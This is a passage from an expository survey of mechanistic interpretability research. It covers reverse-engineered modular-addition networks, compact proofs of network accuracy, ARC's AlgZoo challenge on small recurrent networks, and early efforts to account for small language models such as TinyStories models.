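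The next check was on the MLP's activations. Along each of those ten directions, the output should be the cosine or sine of the sum's angle, and that one wave accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the neuron's behavior.

A pattern can exist in a network without being of any use to it, so the researchers also ran ablations:

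| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 tidy neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among the answers would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance.

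In two of the rows, the simplified network performs better than the original. This is good evidence that the waves produce the network's correct answers, but it also means that the original contains something the explanation leaves out, which slightly hurts performance. The five waves account for 95% of the variation in the logits, and a complete explanation of this network would also have to cover the other 5%.

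Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024), a retitled version of the paper on the four axioms, has since presented the missing evidence for the prefix axioms, which test whether errors build up from step to step.

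The explanation also helped researchers understand "grokking", in which networks like this one memorise the training examples early, fail on all other examples for thousands of rounds, and then suddenly succeed. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much of the network's performance depended on the five frequencies. The circuit formed gradually between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, while the network was still failing on the other examples. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), grokking is the setting in which researchers have demonstrated this use of interpretability most completely. But the measure requires knowing the final algorithm first, so it could not have predicted the jump in a network that nobody had yet explained.

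### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that transformers don't always add with the algorithm these five networks share. They call that algorithm the Clock. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and, in some, fixed the attention so that every position always got the same weight. The heads in those networks could no longer multiply, but the networks still learned to add perfectly.

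These networks average the two points on the circle instead. On the clock face, the midpoint between 7 (at 210°) and 8 (at 240°) lies in the direction 225°. The midpoint between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the opposite direction, 45°. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint somewhere on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The lines cut the disc into slices, which is why the algorithm is called "Pizza". To read off the answer, the network doubles the angle, so 45° becomes 90°, and 225° becomes 450°, which is the same direction as 90°. The network can do this without multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

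The method has a weakness. On the clock face, 4 and 10 are directly opposite each other, and so are 5 and 11. Both midpoints are at the exact centre, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. No two of the numbers from 0 to 58 are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. In the formula for the logits, this appears as an extra factor that the Clock lacks:

Clock: cos θ(a+b−c)

Pizza: |cos θ(a−b)/2| × cos θ(a+b−c)

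The factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Zhong and colleagues used it to tell the algorithms apart, because the logit of the right answer should depend on the difference between the inputs in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. When they reduced a fixed-attention network to a single frequency, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for 75%.

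Both kinds of network always give the correct answer and arrange their embeddings in circles, so a researcher who examined only the embeddings would have classified every network as a Clock.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of the attention between fixed and normal. The networks switched from Pizza to Clock quite abruptly, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Of the one-layer networks that learned addition modulo 59 perfectly, only 34% had cleanly circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest were neither Pizza nor Clock. Their embeddings were shaped like lines or tangled three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for future study. Most of the networks in this sample that learned the task therefore remained unexplained, but the percentages depend on a strict cut-off and an unusual mix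 of settings, so they don't describe transformers in general.

### How the neurons double an angle

Nanda and colleagues had identified the waves that enter and leave the MLP, and Zhong and colleagues had confirmed, by running every input, that the MLP of a Pizza network doubles the angle. Neither group explained how the neurons perform these computations. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the neurons carry out numerical integration, estimating the area under a curve by adding up the areas of rectangles.

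Their main network also adds modulo 59 with fixed attention. Nearly every neuron works mostly at one frequency. It receives a cosine wave shifted by an angle φ of its own, and ReLU cuts off the negative half. The neuron then adds the result to the logits, multiplied by an output weight that varies with the answer c as another cosine wave. The shift of this second wave is almost exactly 2φ. Since the shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates the integral

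∫ ReLU[cos(θ(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(θc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos θ(a+b−c)

taken over all values of φ. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The half-angle on the left is the direction of the midpoint, and the full angle on the right is what the network needs. The doubling comes from the cut: a cosine without its negative half is no longer a pure wave, and it contains a component at twice the frequency. The output weights pick out that component, and the others cancel.

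Yip and colleagues compared the sum over neurons with the exact integral on every input and found an average error of 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also derived a guarantee from the weights alone, in the style of a compact proof, but it shows only that the error is below 48% to 70%. The gap between the guaranteed and measured errors arises because some stretches of the curve have too many rectangles and others too few. These errors partly cancel in practice, but Yip and colleagues had no way to prove this with little computation.

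They also explained why the logits of their network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, even though fixed attention should rule out the Clock. Each neuron has a weaker wave at twice its main frequency, which favours the right answer exactly where the two inputs are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles at a related frequency and concluded that these circles mattered little to the final predictions.

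Out of 151 networks trained with different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Within those 100, the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The explanation therefore holds for many of the networks but not all, and it doesn't automatically apply to the original modulo-113 network, whose attention isn't fixed. This explanation of the neurons in a simpler related network came nearly two years after the announcement that a network had been fully reverse-engineered.

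More recent papers try to explain why training produces waves. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a simplified network learns the frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest in its inputs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights. Other researchers have found the same waves in networks with harder tasks. In *Assign and Add* (2026), the network has to look up the values of variables before adding them, and one of its neurons matches the theoretical formula almost perfectly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies a network that receives pictures of two numbers and generates a picture of their sum. The separate waves appear in its attention layer, and their products appear in its MLP. Unlike Nanda and colleagues, researchers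 studying a new network of this kind therefore know what to look for.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Networks without an MLP are easier to reason about, and Gross and colleagues chose one for their compact proofs. It takes four numbers between 0 and 63 and returns the largest. It has one attention head and a 32-dimensional residual stream. They trained 151 such networks, and the table below gives averages over them.

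The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 41, 7, 40, then 41 gets about 77% of the attention, 40 gets nearly all of the rest, and the logit for 41 is highest.

Proving the network's accuracy without understanding how it works requires running all 16.8 million sequences. Knowing only how its parts fit together saves most of that work. The head's output is an average, so if the network is right on certain simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it must also be right on mixtures of them.

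The next shortcut relies on the head giving very little attention to numbers well below the largest, whatever the last number is. The proof can therefore treat those numbers as a group and assume that the input contained whichever of them would interfere most with the correct answer.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (run every sequence) | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
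| How the parts fit together | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also that attention grows with size | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof strategies whose computation grows most slowly with the size of the network guaranteed an accuracy of only about 30%. If the explanation were exactly true, shortening the proof would not weaken the guarantee. The strongest pattern in the head's attention scores, "larger numbers score higher", is about 600 times stronger than the next one, but ignoring the other patterns still weakens the guarantees. The guarantees tended to be better for networks in which the main pattern was more dominant.

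Ignoring small remainders makes the error bound much looser when they pass through several steps. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices together. Simplifying the product does little harm, but when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't add up in practice, and if so, no short proof would exist.

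Nonlinear parts make this worse. One can multiply a chain of matrices into a single matrix and study that, but a ReLU between two of them prevents this, so each layer needs its own explanation. The guarantees that Yip and colleagues obtained for one MLP were more than ten times looser than the true values. GPT-2 small has 12 MLPs and 25 LayerNorms.

### Using proofs to test rival explanations

A proof with a poor guarantee can still settle an argument, as one did for networks that learned to combine permutations. Five cards, for example, can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as some single one. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single one that replaces them. Modular addition has the same abstract structure, which mathematicians call a group, except that order matters when combining rearrangements.

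Two teams had studied the same networks and reached different conclusions. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues argued that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that each neuron tracks a set of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first card to third place. By their account, the neuron is inactive if the combined rearrangement belongs to its set, and otherwise it favours answers outside it.

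Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. In the typical case, the matrices only rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, much like shuffling five cards. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors. This explains why networks learn one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The second set needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

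Wu and colleagues turned the explanation into a program that builds an idealised network, which follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, testing the ideal network on one input shows how far the right answer's logit exceeds the others on every input. The program then bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer's margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right too.

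Wu and colleagues ran the program on 100 networks. For 45 of them, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing. A similar program based on the account by Stander and colleagues guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that failure to guarantee anything doesn't refute an explanation, since someone might find a better way to turn it into a proof. But when they inspected the networks on which their own program had failed, they found that many did deviate from the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. All 100 networks fitted the descriptions that the two earlier teams had given.

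The usual experiments would not have revealed this. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by intervening on the network's activations. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, the results still appeared to support it.

### A network that checks logical formulas

The tasks described so far are all arithmetic or close to it. Palumbo and colleagues trained a transformer on 2-SAT, a logic problem. A 2-SAT formula consists of clauses with two terms each, such as "p or q" and "p or not q", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. The four clauses "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q" can't all be true, because each rules out one of the four possible settings of p and q. The formulas in the study had ten clauses and up to five variables.

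The network learned a cruder method for 2-SAT than the known fast algorithms. Its first layer gathers each clause into a single representation, and its second layer tests different true/false assignments to the variables. This is good enough because five variables have only 32 possible assignments.

Palumbo and colleagues worked out the first layer from its attention patterns. Attention patterns were not enough to explain the second layer, so they had a program fit decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, to that layer's behaviour. They present evidence that the result satisfies their four axioms. On its own, a fitted tree shows what a part of the network responds to but not how the weights produce the response, so the second layer is explained less deeply than the Pizza neurons are by Yip and colleagues.

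### What the explained networks have in common

In every case, the researchers had a complete description of the task before they began, and for most of these tasks mathematicians had long since worked out the relevant structure. Nanda and colleagues could recognise waves because mathematicians have used them to describe repeating patterns for two centuries, and Wu and colleagues relied on the equally mature theory of groups. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting the next word.

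The arithmetic tasks also have few enough inputs to try them all: 3,481 pairs modulo 59, 12,769 modulo 113, 14,400 pairs of rearrangements and 16.8 million sequences of four numbers. Much of the evidence depends on trying every input. That is how Yip and colleagues know that their integral is accurate to within 5%, since the proof alone guarantees much less accuracy. The 2-SAT network is an exception. There are more than 10^15 ways to write ten clauses over five variables, so Palumbo and colleagues had to estimate their error rates from samples.

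Explaining these networks took little computing power but a lot of human analysis. Yip and colleagues used less than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for all their experiments, including training the 151 networks. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", and they expect larger models to require automated methods. Gross and colleagues, a team of eight, devised 102 proof strategies for a network whose mechanism can be described in one sentence.

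A small network can still be hard to explain. ARC has trained networks to find the second-largest number in a list, and some remain unexplained even though they have only a few hundred parameters, about a thousandth as many as the modulo-113 network.

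## Why do some networks with a few hundred parameters still resist explanation?

The networks that find the second-largest number belong to AlgZoo, a collection that ARC released in January 2026 as a challenge to anyone who hopes to explain networks in full. It contains four families of recurrent networks and transformers, each trained on its own simple task, with 8 to 1,408 parameters per network. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest on which it has spent substantial effort has 432, and ARC has failed to fully understand it.

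ARC complains that researchers have put too much work into partly explaining enormous models and too little into fully explaining slightly complicated ones, where "fully" means meeting the surprise-accounting standard. ARC has not met that standard on the 432-parameter network, nor has it passed its easier test of matching random sampling.

### Two neurons that compare two numbers

The task is to read a sequence of numbers and name the position of the second-largest. For 4, 9, 7, the answer is the third position. ARC draws the numbers from a standard normal distribution, so most lie between −2 and 2.

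A recurrent network reads the sequence one number at a time. It keeps a short list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates the list at every step using the same weights:

new state = ReLU(W_hh · old state + W_hi · number just read)

After the network reads the last number, a third set of weights, W_oh, turns the hidden state into one logit for each position, and the position with the highest logit is the answer. With two hidden neurons and sequences of two numbers, the three sets contain 4, 2 and 4 weights, or ten parameters in total.

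In a sequence of two, the second-largest number is just the smaller one. ARC wrote down weights that find it every time. All of them are 1 or −1, and they amount to these rules, where A and B are the two hidden neurons and x is the number just read:

- new A = ReLU(x − A + B)
- new B = ReLU(A − B − x)
- logit for the first position = A − B
- logit for the second position = B − A

For the sequence (3, 1), the hidden state starts at (0, 0). Reading 3 gives A = ReLU(3) = 3 and B = ReLU(−3) = 0, so the state is (3, 0). Reading 1 gives A = ReLU(1 − 3) = 0 and B = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, so the state is (0, 2). The logits are −2 and 2, so the network outputs the second position, which holds the 1.

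The same thing happens with any two numbers. After the first step, A − B equals the first number, whether it is positive or negative. After the second step, A is the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and B is the amount by which it falls short. At most one of them is above zero. If it is A, the first number is smaller, and if it is B, the second is smaller.

### Forty bits for ten parameters

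The network that ARC trained on this task has the same pattern of signs, once its neurons are rescaled in a way that doesn't change its answers. But its weights are not exactly 1 and −1, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 sequences. ARC's explanation has to account for both the correct answers and the mistakes.

Suppose the rules were A = ReLU(x − 0.9A + B) and B = ReLU(1.1A − B − x), with invented weights of the kind that training might produce. On the sequence (3, 2.9), the final state is (0.2, 0.4), so both neurons are active, which never happens in the hand-built network. The answer is right only because the errors in the two weights cancel.

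ARC generalises this by treating the two inputs as a point on a plane. Lines from the origin divide the plane into six regions, and within each region the gap between the two logits is a fixed weighted difference of the inputs, a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. In four regions one input is clearly larger, and the network answers correctly as long as the right coefficient is bigger. The other two regions contain the line on which the inputs are equal, so a₀ and a₁ have to match there. In the trained network they match to about 1 part in 2¹¹. The mismatch tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from the true one. The sliver between the two lines covers 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the plane, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

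The surprise in this explanation comes from the facts ARC had to look up in the weights:

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients match to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the two middle regions | 22 bits |
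| Total | 40 bits |

The calculation was nearly exact, so almost no surprise is left over. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied the 40 bits, since it probably did have to tune the middle regions that finely. The explanation also needs only a handful of arithmetic operations, while measuring such a rare error by sampling would take tens of thousands of sequences.

### Too many regions to check

ARC calls this analysis "brute force" because it goes through the regions one by one. It stops working as soon as the network reads more numbers. Each number acts as another layer in which each neuron can be on or off, so the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the input. If each extra number multiplied the regions by four (an invented rate), a network reading ten numbers would have about 390,000 of them. Checking one yes-or-no fact in each region would take about 390,000 bits.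 The weights of the 432-parameter network take up fewer than 14,000 bits at 32 bits each, and training cannot have put more information than that into them. By ARC's standard, the list of checks would explain nothing, even though it would be accurate.

The 32-parameter network, which has four hidden neurons and reads three numbers, is already large enough that ARC did not accept a pure list of regions as an explanation. Its researchers looked for approximate symmetries, so that one check could cover several similar cases. This gave two estimates of the network's accuracy, one needing more computation than the other, and both roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, which is right 98.5% of the time, but the analysis was good enough for ARC to build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

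### Inside the 432-parameter network

The next network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC gave up on regions and looked for features, as interpretability researchers usually do. It found five neurons, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, that take almost no input from the other eleven. Rounding their weights to 0, 1 and −1 gives rules that one can follow by hand. On a sequence that begins 2, 5, 3, four of them would take these values:

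| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds how much the latest number exceeds it, if at all. Their sum is the running maximum (counting zero as an extra member of the sequence). Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls below that maximum. Neuron 6 measures the same shortfall, but with the number just before the latest left out of the maximum.

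ARC calls a quantity like the one in neuron 6 a "leave-one-out maximum". Leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and then the maximum drops to the second-largest. In the last row, neuron 7 is above zero, so an earlier number was bigger than 3. Neuron 6 is zero, so no earlier number except the 5 was bigger than 3. So 3 is the second-largest number so far. Neuron 1 computes the same kind of quantity but leaves out the number two places before the latest.

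ARC extended the idea by hand-building a network that uses 22 hidden neurons to compute all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. The trained network does not use this algorithm. It has only 16 neurons, too few for that construction, and most of the eleven neurons that ARC set aside are densely connected to one another.

The roles of the five neurons are also only approximate, and ARC has not worked out how much the approximations matter. The errors are larger for more complicated neurons. An account in which neurons compute exact maxima cannot explain why the network fails on 4.7% of sequences rather than 1% or 10%.

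The network's accuracy is easy to estimate by sampling. Running the network on one sequence takes about 2,900 multiplications, so ten thousand random sequences take about 29 million, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. The resulting estimate is typically within 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. ARC's challenge is to do as well from the weights alone with the same amount of arithmetic. Because one estimate could be close by luck, ARC proposes averaging the squared error over many copies of the network, each with enough random noise added to its weights to change the accuracy noticeably. ARC has said it would consider success a major research breakthrough.

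### What readers of the challenge found

ARC also posted the challenge on the forum LessWrong, where some readers tried it. One fitted four neurons (1, 6, 7 and 8) with a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those neurons' activations, though only about 95% on some subsets. The reader called this far from complete by ARC's standards, because they had only partly worked out how the weights produce the pattern and had not yet found how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

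Another reader, Keane, went further. In his account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads more numbers, so its angle indicates how long ago something happened. The output weights convert that angle into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size separates the case where the largest number comes first from the case where the second-largest does. He also found that removing almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy, so the neurons that ARC had not explained also contribute to the network's performance.

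ARC replied that he seemed to be getting close and asked whether he could turn the argument into an estimate of the accuracy. That would require deducing the correlations from the weights, whereas so far he had observed them by running the network.

Keane next tried to address the rapid growth in the number of regions. He noticed that after the network reads a large number, the set of active neurons follows a fairly stable sequence. If we know which neurons are active at each step, we know which ReLUs pass their input on and which block it, so we can combine all the remaining steps into a single matrix. He needed a separate matrix for each placement of the two largest numbers, or 90 matrices for ten positions. A few directions in each matrix accounted for most of the variation in the logits.

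He wasn't sure he had followed the brief, and there is reason to doubt that his method gives the network's accuracy. It predicts the final state from the two largest numbers alone, but he had found earlier that setting the other eight to zero raises the accuracy to 100%. The simplification that made the network readable also removed all its mistakes, which an estimate of its accuracy has to predict.

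### Better estimates, but for untrained networks

The challenge apparently still stood at the end of August. In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Jacob Hilton (2026), ARC's vice-president of research, described these networks as remarkably hard to interpret and recommended matching sampling as a practical intermediate target.

ARC has met that target for a different kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) is about stacks of ReLU layers whose weights are random, as they are before training. The problem is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs without running it.

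The first step of such an estimate is easy to do by hand. If a neuron has weights 3 and 4 on two independent inputs from the standard normal distribution, their weighted sum is also normal, with a standard deviation of 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²). After ReLU, a normal variable centred on zero has an average of about 0.4 times its original standard deviation, so the neuron's average output is about 2. ARC's algorithm carries such statistics from layer to layer, along with the correlations between neurons and more complicated relationships among several neurons. It tracks more of these relationships when it is allowed more computation.

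ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* mainly tests its algorithm on a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The best versions of the algorithm beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, and in some cases reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They were often slower on a real machine, because ARC had not optimised the code. The network has about 330,000 parameters, more than 700 times as many as the AlgZoo network that ARC cannot explain, so the number of parameters is evidently not what makes AlgZoo difficult.

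Training is a large part of the reason. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many unrelated contributions, so its input is close to a normal distribution and only the simplest deviations matter. Training creates non-random relationships between neurons, like the one in the hand-built two-neuron network, where A and B are each active half the time but never together. Two unrelated neurons would be active together a quarter of the time. ARC expects that, in a trained network, particular relationships among many neurons can matter a great deal, and its algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. ARC hopes to assemble this advice one step at a time during training, but has not yet shown how.

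The 432-parameter network is also recurrent, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* predicts that recurrent networks will be much harder to handle than ordinary layers, even with random weights. Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step, so structure can build up that would be very unlikely if each layer had its own weights. The network also has only 16 neurons, and the new algorithm is guaranteed to outperform sampling only on wide networks.

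Depth is also a problem. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd are running a public competition, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to estimate the average outputs of deeper random networks. ARC acknowledges in the announcement that estimation for trained networks is hard "even for tiny models", and it strongly expects the best algorithms for random networks to avoid sampling. The first phase, on networks 32 layers deep, did not clearly support that expectation. In *Predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, one of 311 entrants, reviewed the published methods and found that mathematics without any sampling was not enough. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives 17 October 2026 as the deadline for the current round.

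### Is the standard too strict?

One could object that ARC is asking for something other than understanding. A mechanic can understand an engine without being able to calculate from the blueprints how often it will fail to start. By the same reasoning, someone who knew what every neuron did in the 432-parameter network would understand it, even if measuring its accuracy was still quicker than deducing it.

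ARC's results support part of this objection. Its algorithm passes the sampling test on random networks, which have learned nothing for anyone to understand. ARC also allows an explanation to be as long as the network. An explanation can therefore pass the test without helping anyone understand the network, and people may still understand a network when the explanation fails. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by Hilton, suggests that the test could formally define mechanistic interpretability. That definition would leave out what most people in the field mean by the term.

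But this network would still be unexplained under a looser standard that asked only for a plain description of what each neuron does and how the weights make it do that. ARC assigned roles to five of its 16 neurons. The readers' accounts of the rest are partial, and they describe behaviour more than they derive it from the weights. Keane's ablations suggest that nearly all the neurons matter.

ARC also has a practical reason to compete with sampling at estimating accuracy, even though sampling does this well. It ultimately cares about events too rare to sample. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and no feasible number of trials would produce it. Someone who knew that the disaster required these three failures could estimate the probability of each separately with a few million trials and multiply the results.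 Estimating ordinary accuracy is practice for such cases, because sampling can check the deduced answer.

Some facts about a network may have no explanation. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), former ARC researcher Matolcsi argues that a language model puts "Obama" after "Barack" because its training text does, and that it is unclear how to separate such brute facts from behaviour that needs explaining. Paul Christiano, who has since returned to lead ARC, replied in 2026 that ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system and to take only facts about the outside world as given. For example, he says ARC should be able to deduce how much losing its queen lowers a chess-playing model's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out the games.

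AlgZoo is a fair test of that claim because its inputs are random numbers from a known distribution, with no facts about the world to appeal to. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano considers it very likely that every computation has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. The 432-parameter network is mainly evidence about tractability. Nobody has shown that it lacks a short explanation, but a capable team and several volunteers have looked for one without success.

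It is less clear how much this implies for larger models. ARC argues that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so fully explaining a language model practically requires being able to explain these networks first. That seems right about the tasks, but a language model may do them with different mechanisms. The clean solution ARC built by hand needs 22 neurons and the trained network had only 16, so the network may be hard to explain partly because it was too small for that solution. A larger network might learn something closer to it.

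## How much of a small model that writes English has been accounted for?

Language models are easiest to interpret when they have attention heads but no MLPs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed how to rewrite one such model, with a single layer, as a set of lookup tables. A model like this writes poor English, but it learns from ordinary text, so nobody knows in advance which algorithm to look for.

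### Models with only attention heads

One table comes from multiplying the embedding matrix by the matrix that produces the logits. It scores every pair of current and next tokens, so " Obama" might score highly after " Barack". Each attention head adds two tables. One shows how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token, and the other shows which next tokens become more likely when the head attends to a given token. Together, these two tables give rules that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", the head raises the logit of "mind".

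The tables also predict particular mistakes. Suppose one head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head can't match the endings to the prepositions, so it also makes "keep … in bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in trained models, which is good evidence that the tables describe what the models do.

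With GPT-2's vocabulary, each table would have 2.5 billion entries. A reader could use the tables to look up why the model made a given prediction, but they are too long to read in full and far longer than the weights they came from. So the model is well understood if it's enough to be able to explain any one prediction, but not if the explanation has to be short.

A head in a one-layer model can choose where to attend only from the tokens themselves and their positions. It can't search for whatever followed the last "Ada", because nothing at the next position records that "Ada" came before it. A second layer makes this possible, through the two-head induction circuit. Suppose the text so far is "Ada Lovelace met Mary. Ada", with one token per word and one for the full stop. The second head gives a position a score of 5 if the preceding token that the first head recorded there matches the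 current one, and 0 otherwise (all the numbers here are invented):

| Token | Preceding token, as recorded by the first head | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| Lovelace | Ada | 5 | 96.7% |
| met | Lovelace | 0 | 0.7% |
| Mary | met | 0 | 0.7% |
| . | Mary | 0 | 0.7% |
| Ada (current) | . | 0 | 0.7% |

If the second head raises each token's logit by 6 times its attention weight on that token, the logit of "Lovelace" rises by 5.8. That multiplies the odds of "Lovelace" by about 330, which would raise a probability of 0.1% to about 25%. Real induction heads are more complicated than this, as Redwood's causal scrubbing test showed.

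### Why MLPs put an end to the tables

Once the attention weights are fixed, an attention-only model only multiplies by matrices and adds. Each earlier token therefore contributes to the logits separately, and researchers can tabulate each token's contribution on its own. They can't do this with an MLP, because each neuron responds nonlinearly to the sum of everything in the residual stream.

A ReLU neuron that receives 1 if "keep" is present, 1 if "in" is present, and a constant −1 outputs 0 for either word alone and 1 for both together. A table that lists words one at a time can't record this behaviour, and a table of combinations would have to cover 2.5 billion pairs of tokens and 127 trillion triples. Elhage and colleagues had much less success interpreting MLPs than attention heads, and MLPs hold two-thirds of the parameters in each GPT-2 layer.

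### A hand-written program that talks

The smallest models that write passable English have MLPs. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained models on short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a three- or four-year-old would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories. Interpretability researchers have since proposed these models as a target for full reverse-engineering because they are fluent but much smaller than GPT-2 small.

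Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, has said that success would mean being able to write a talking program by hand, without training anything. He compares himself to someone from the 17th century looking at a modern car, for whom a list of parts is useless until he knows what an engine is. His goal resembles the program standard, but he cares more about learning the principles than about matching the network exactly.

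Some people who replied to him doubted that such a readable program exists. They suspected that a language model is mostly a large collection of rules of thumb. One guessed that translating a TinyStories model into code would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled rules. A one-layer TinyStories model with 21 million parameters takes up 84 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter, so the program might be no shorter than the model.

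The one-layer model may also be too simple a target. In samples that one researcher posted, it used a character's name consistently but repeatedly lost track of the plot, while a two-layer model wrote a story that nearly made sense. A program that reproduced the one-layer model would therefore explain grammar better than coherence.

### How much do word counts predict?

If the rules of thumb are simple, counting words should reproduce many of a model's predictions. Nguyen (2024) tested this in *Understanding Transformers via N-Gram Statistics*. An n-gram rule counts what followed the same few tokens in the training text. After "went to the", it might favour "park" because the children in the stories often go there. Nguyen's rules used up to seven preceding tokens and could ignore some of them. Their top choice matched the transformer's 79% of the time on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia.

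These percentages overstate how well the rules explain the model. For each prediction, Nguyen used whichever rule came closest to the model's own output, so the rules don't explain how the model selects a rule. Two predictions can also have the same top choice but differ in all their other probabilities. The counts come from the training text, so a match doesn't show how the weights produce the prediction.

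*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) identifies small subsets of the weights, in models of up to a billion parameters, that predict the next token from the current one alone. These subsets can be less than 0.2% of the parameters and are mostly in the first MLP. The models perform much worse without them. Models with MLPs therefore still contain word-pair rules something like Elhage's first table, but these rules make up a tiny part of the network.

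### Splitting every matrix into simple pieces

In May 2026, a team from Goodfire and the research programme MATS published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). It describes adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), a method for dividing up all the weights in a model's layers. The team tried VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. The model's residual stream is 768 numbers wide, like GPT-2 small's, and each layer has six attention heads and 3,072 neurons.

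Each layer has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and two MLP matrices, which makes 24 in all. VPD writes every one of them as a sum of pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of its read direction v with the incoming vector, and outputs its write direction u multiplied by the result. Like a neuron without the GELU, it adds a certain vector to the extent that a certain pattern is present. The sum can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can handle features in superposition. VPD keeps whatever the pieces leave out as a remainder, which training makes very small.

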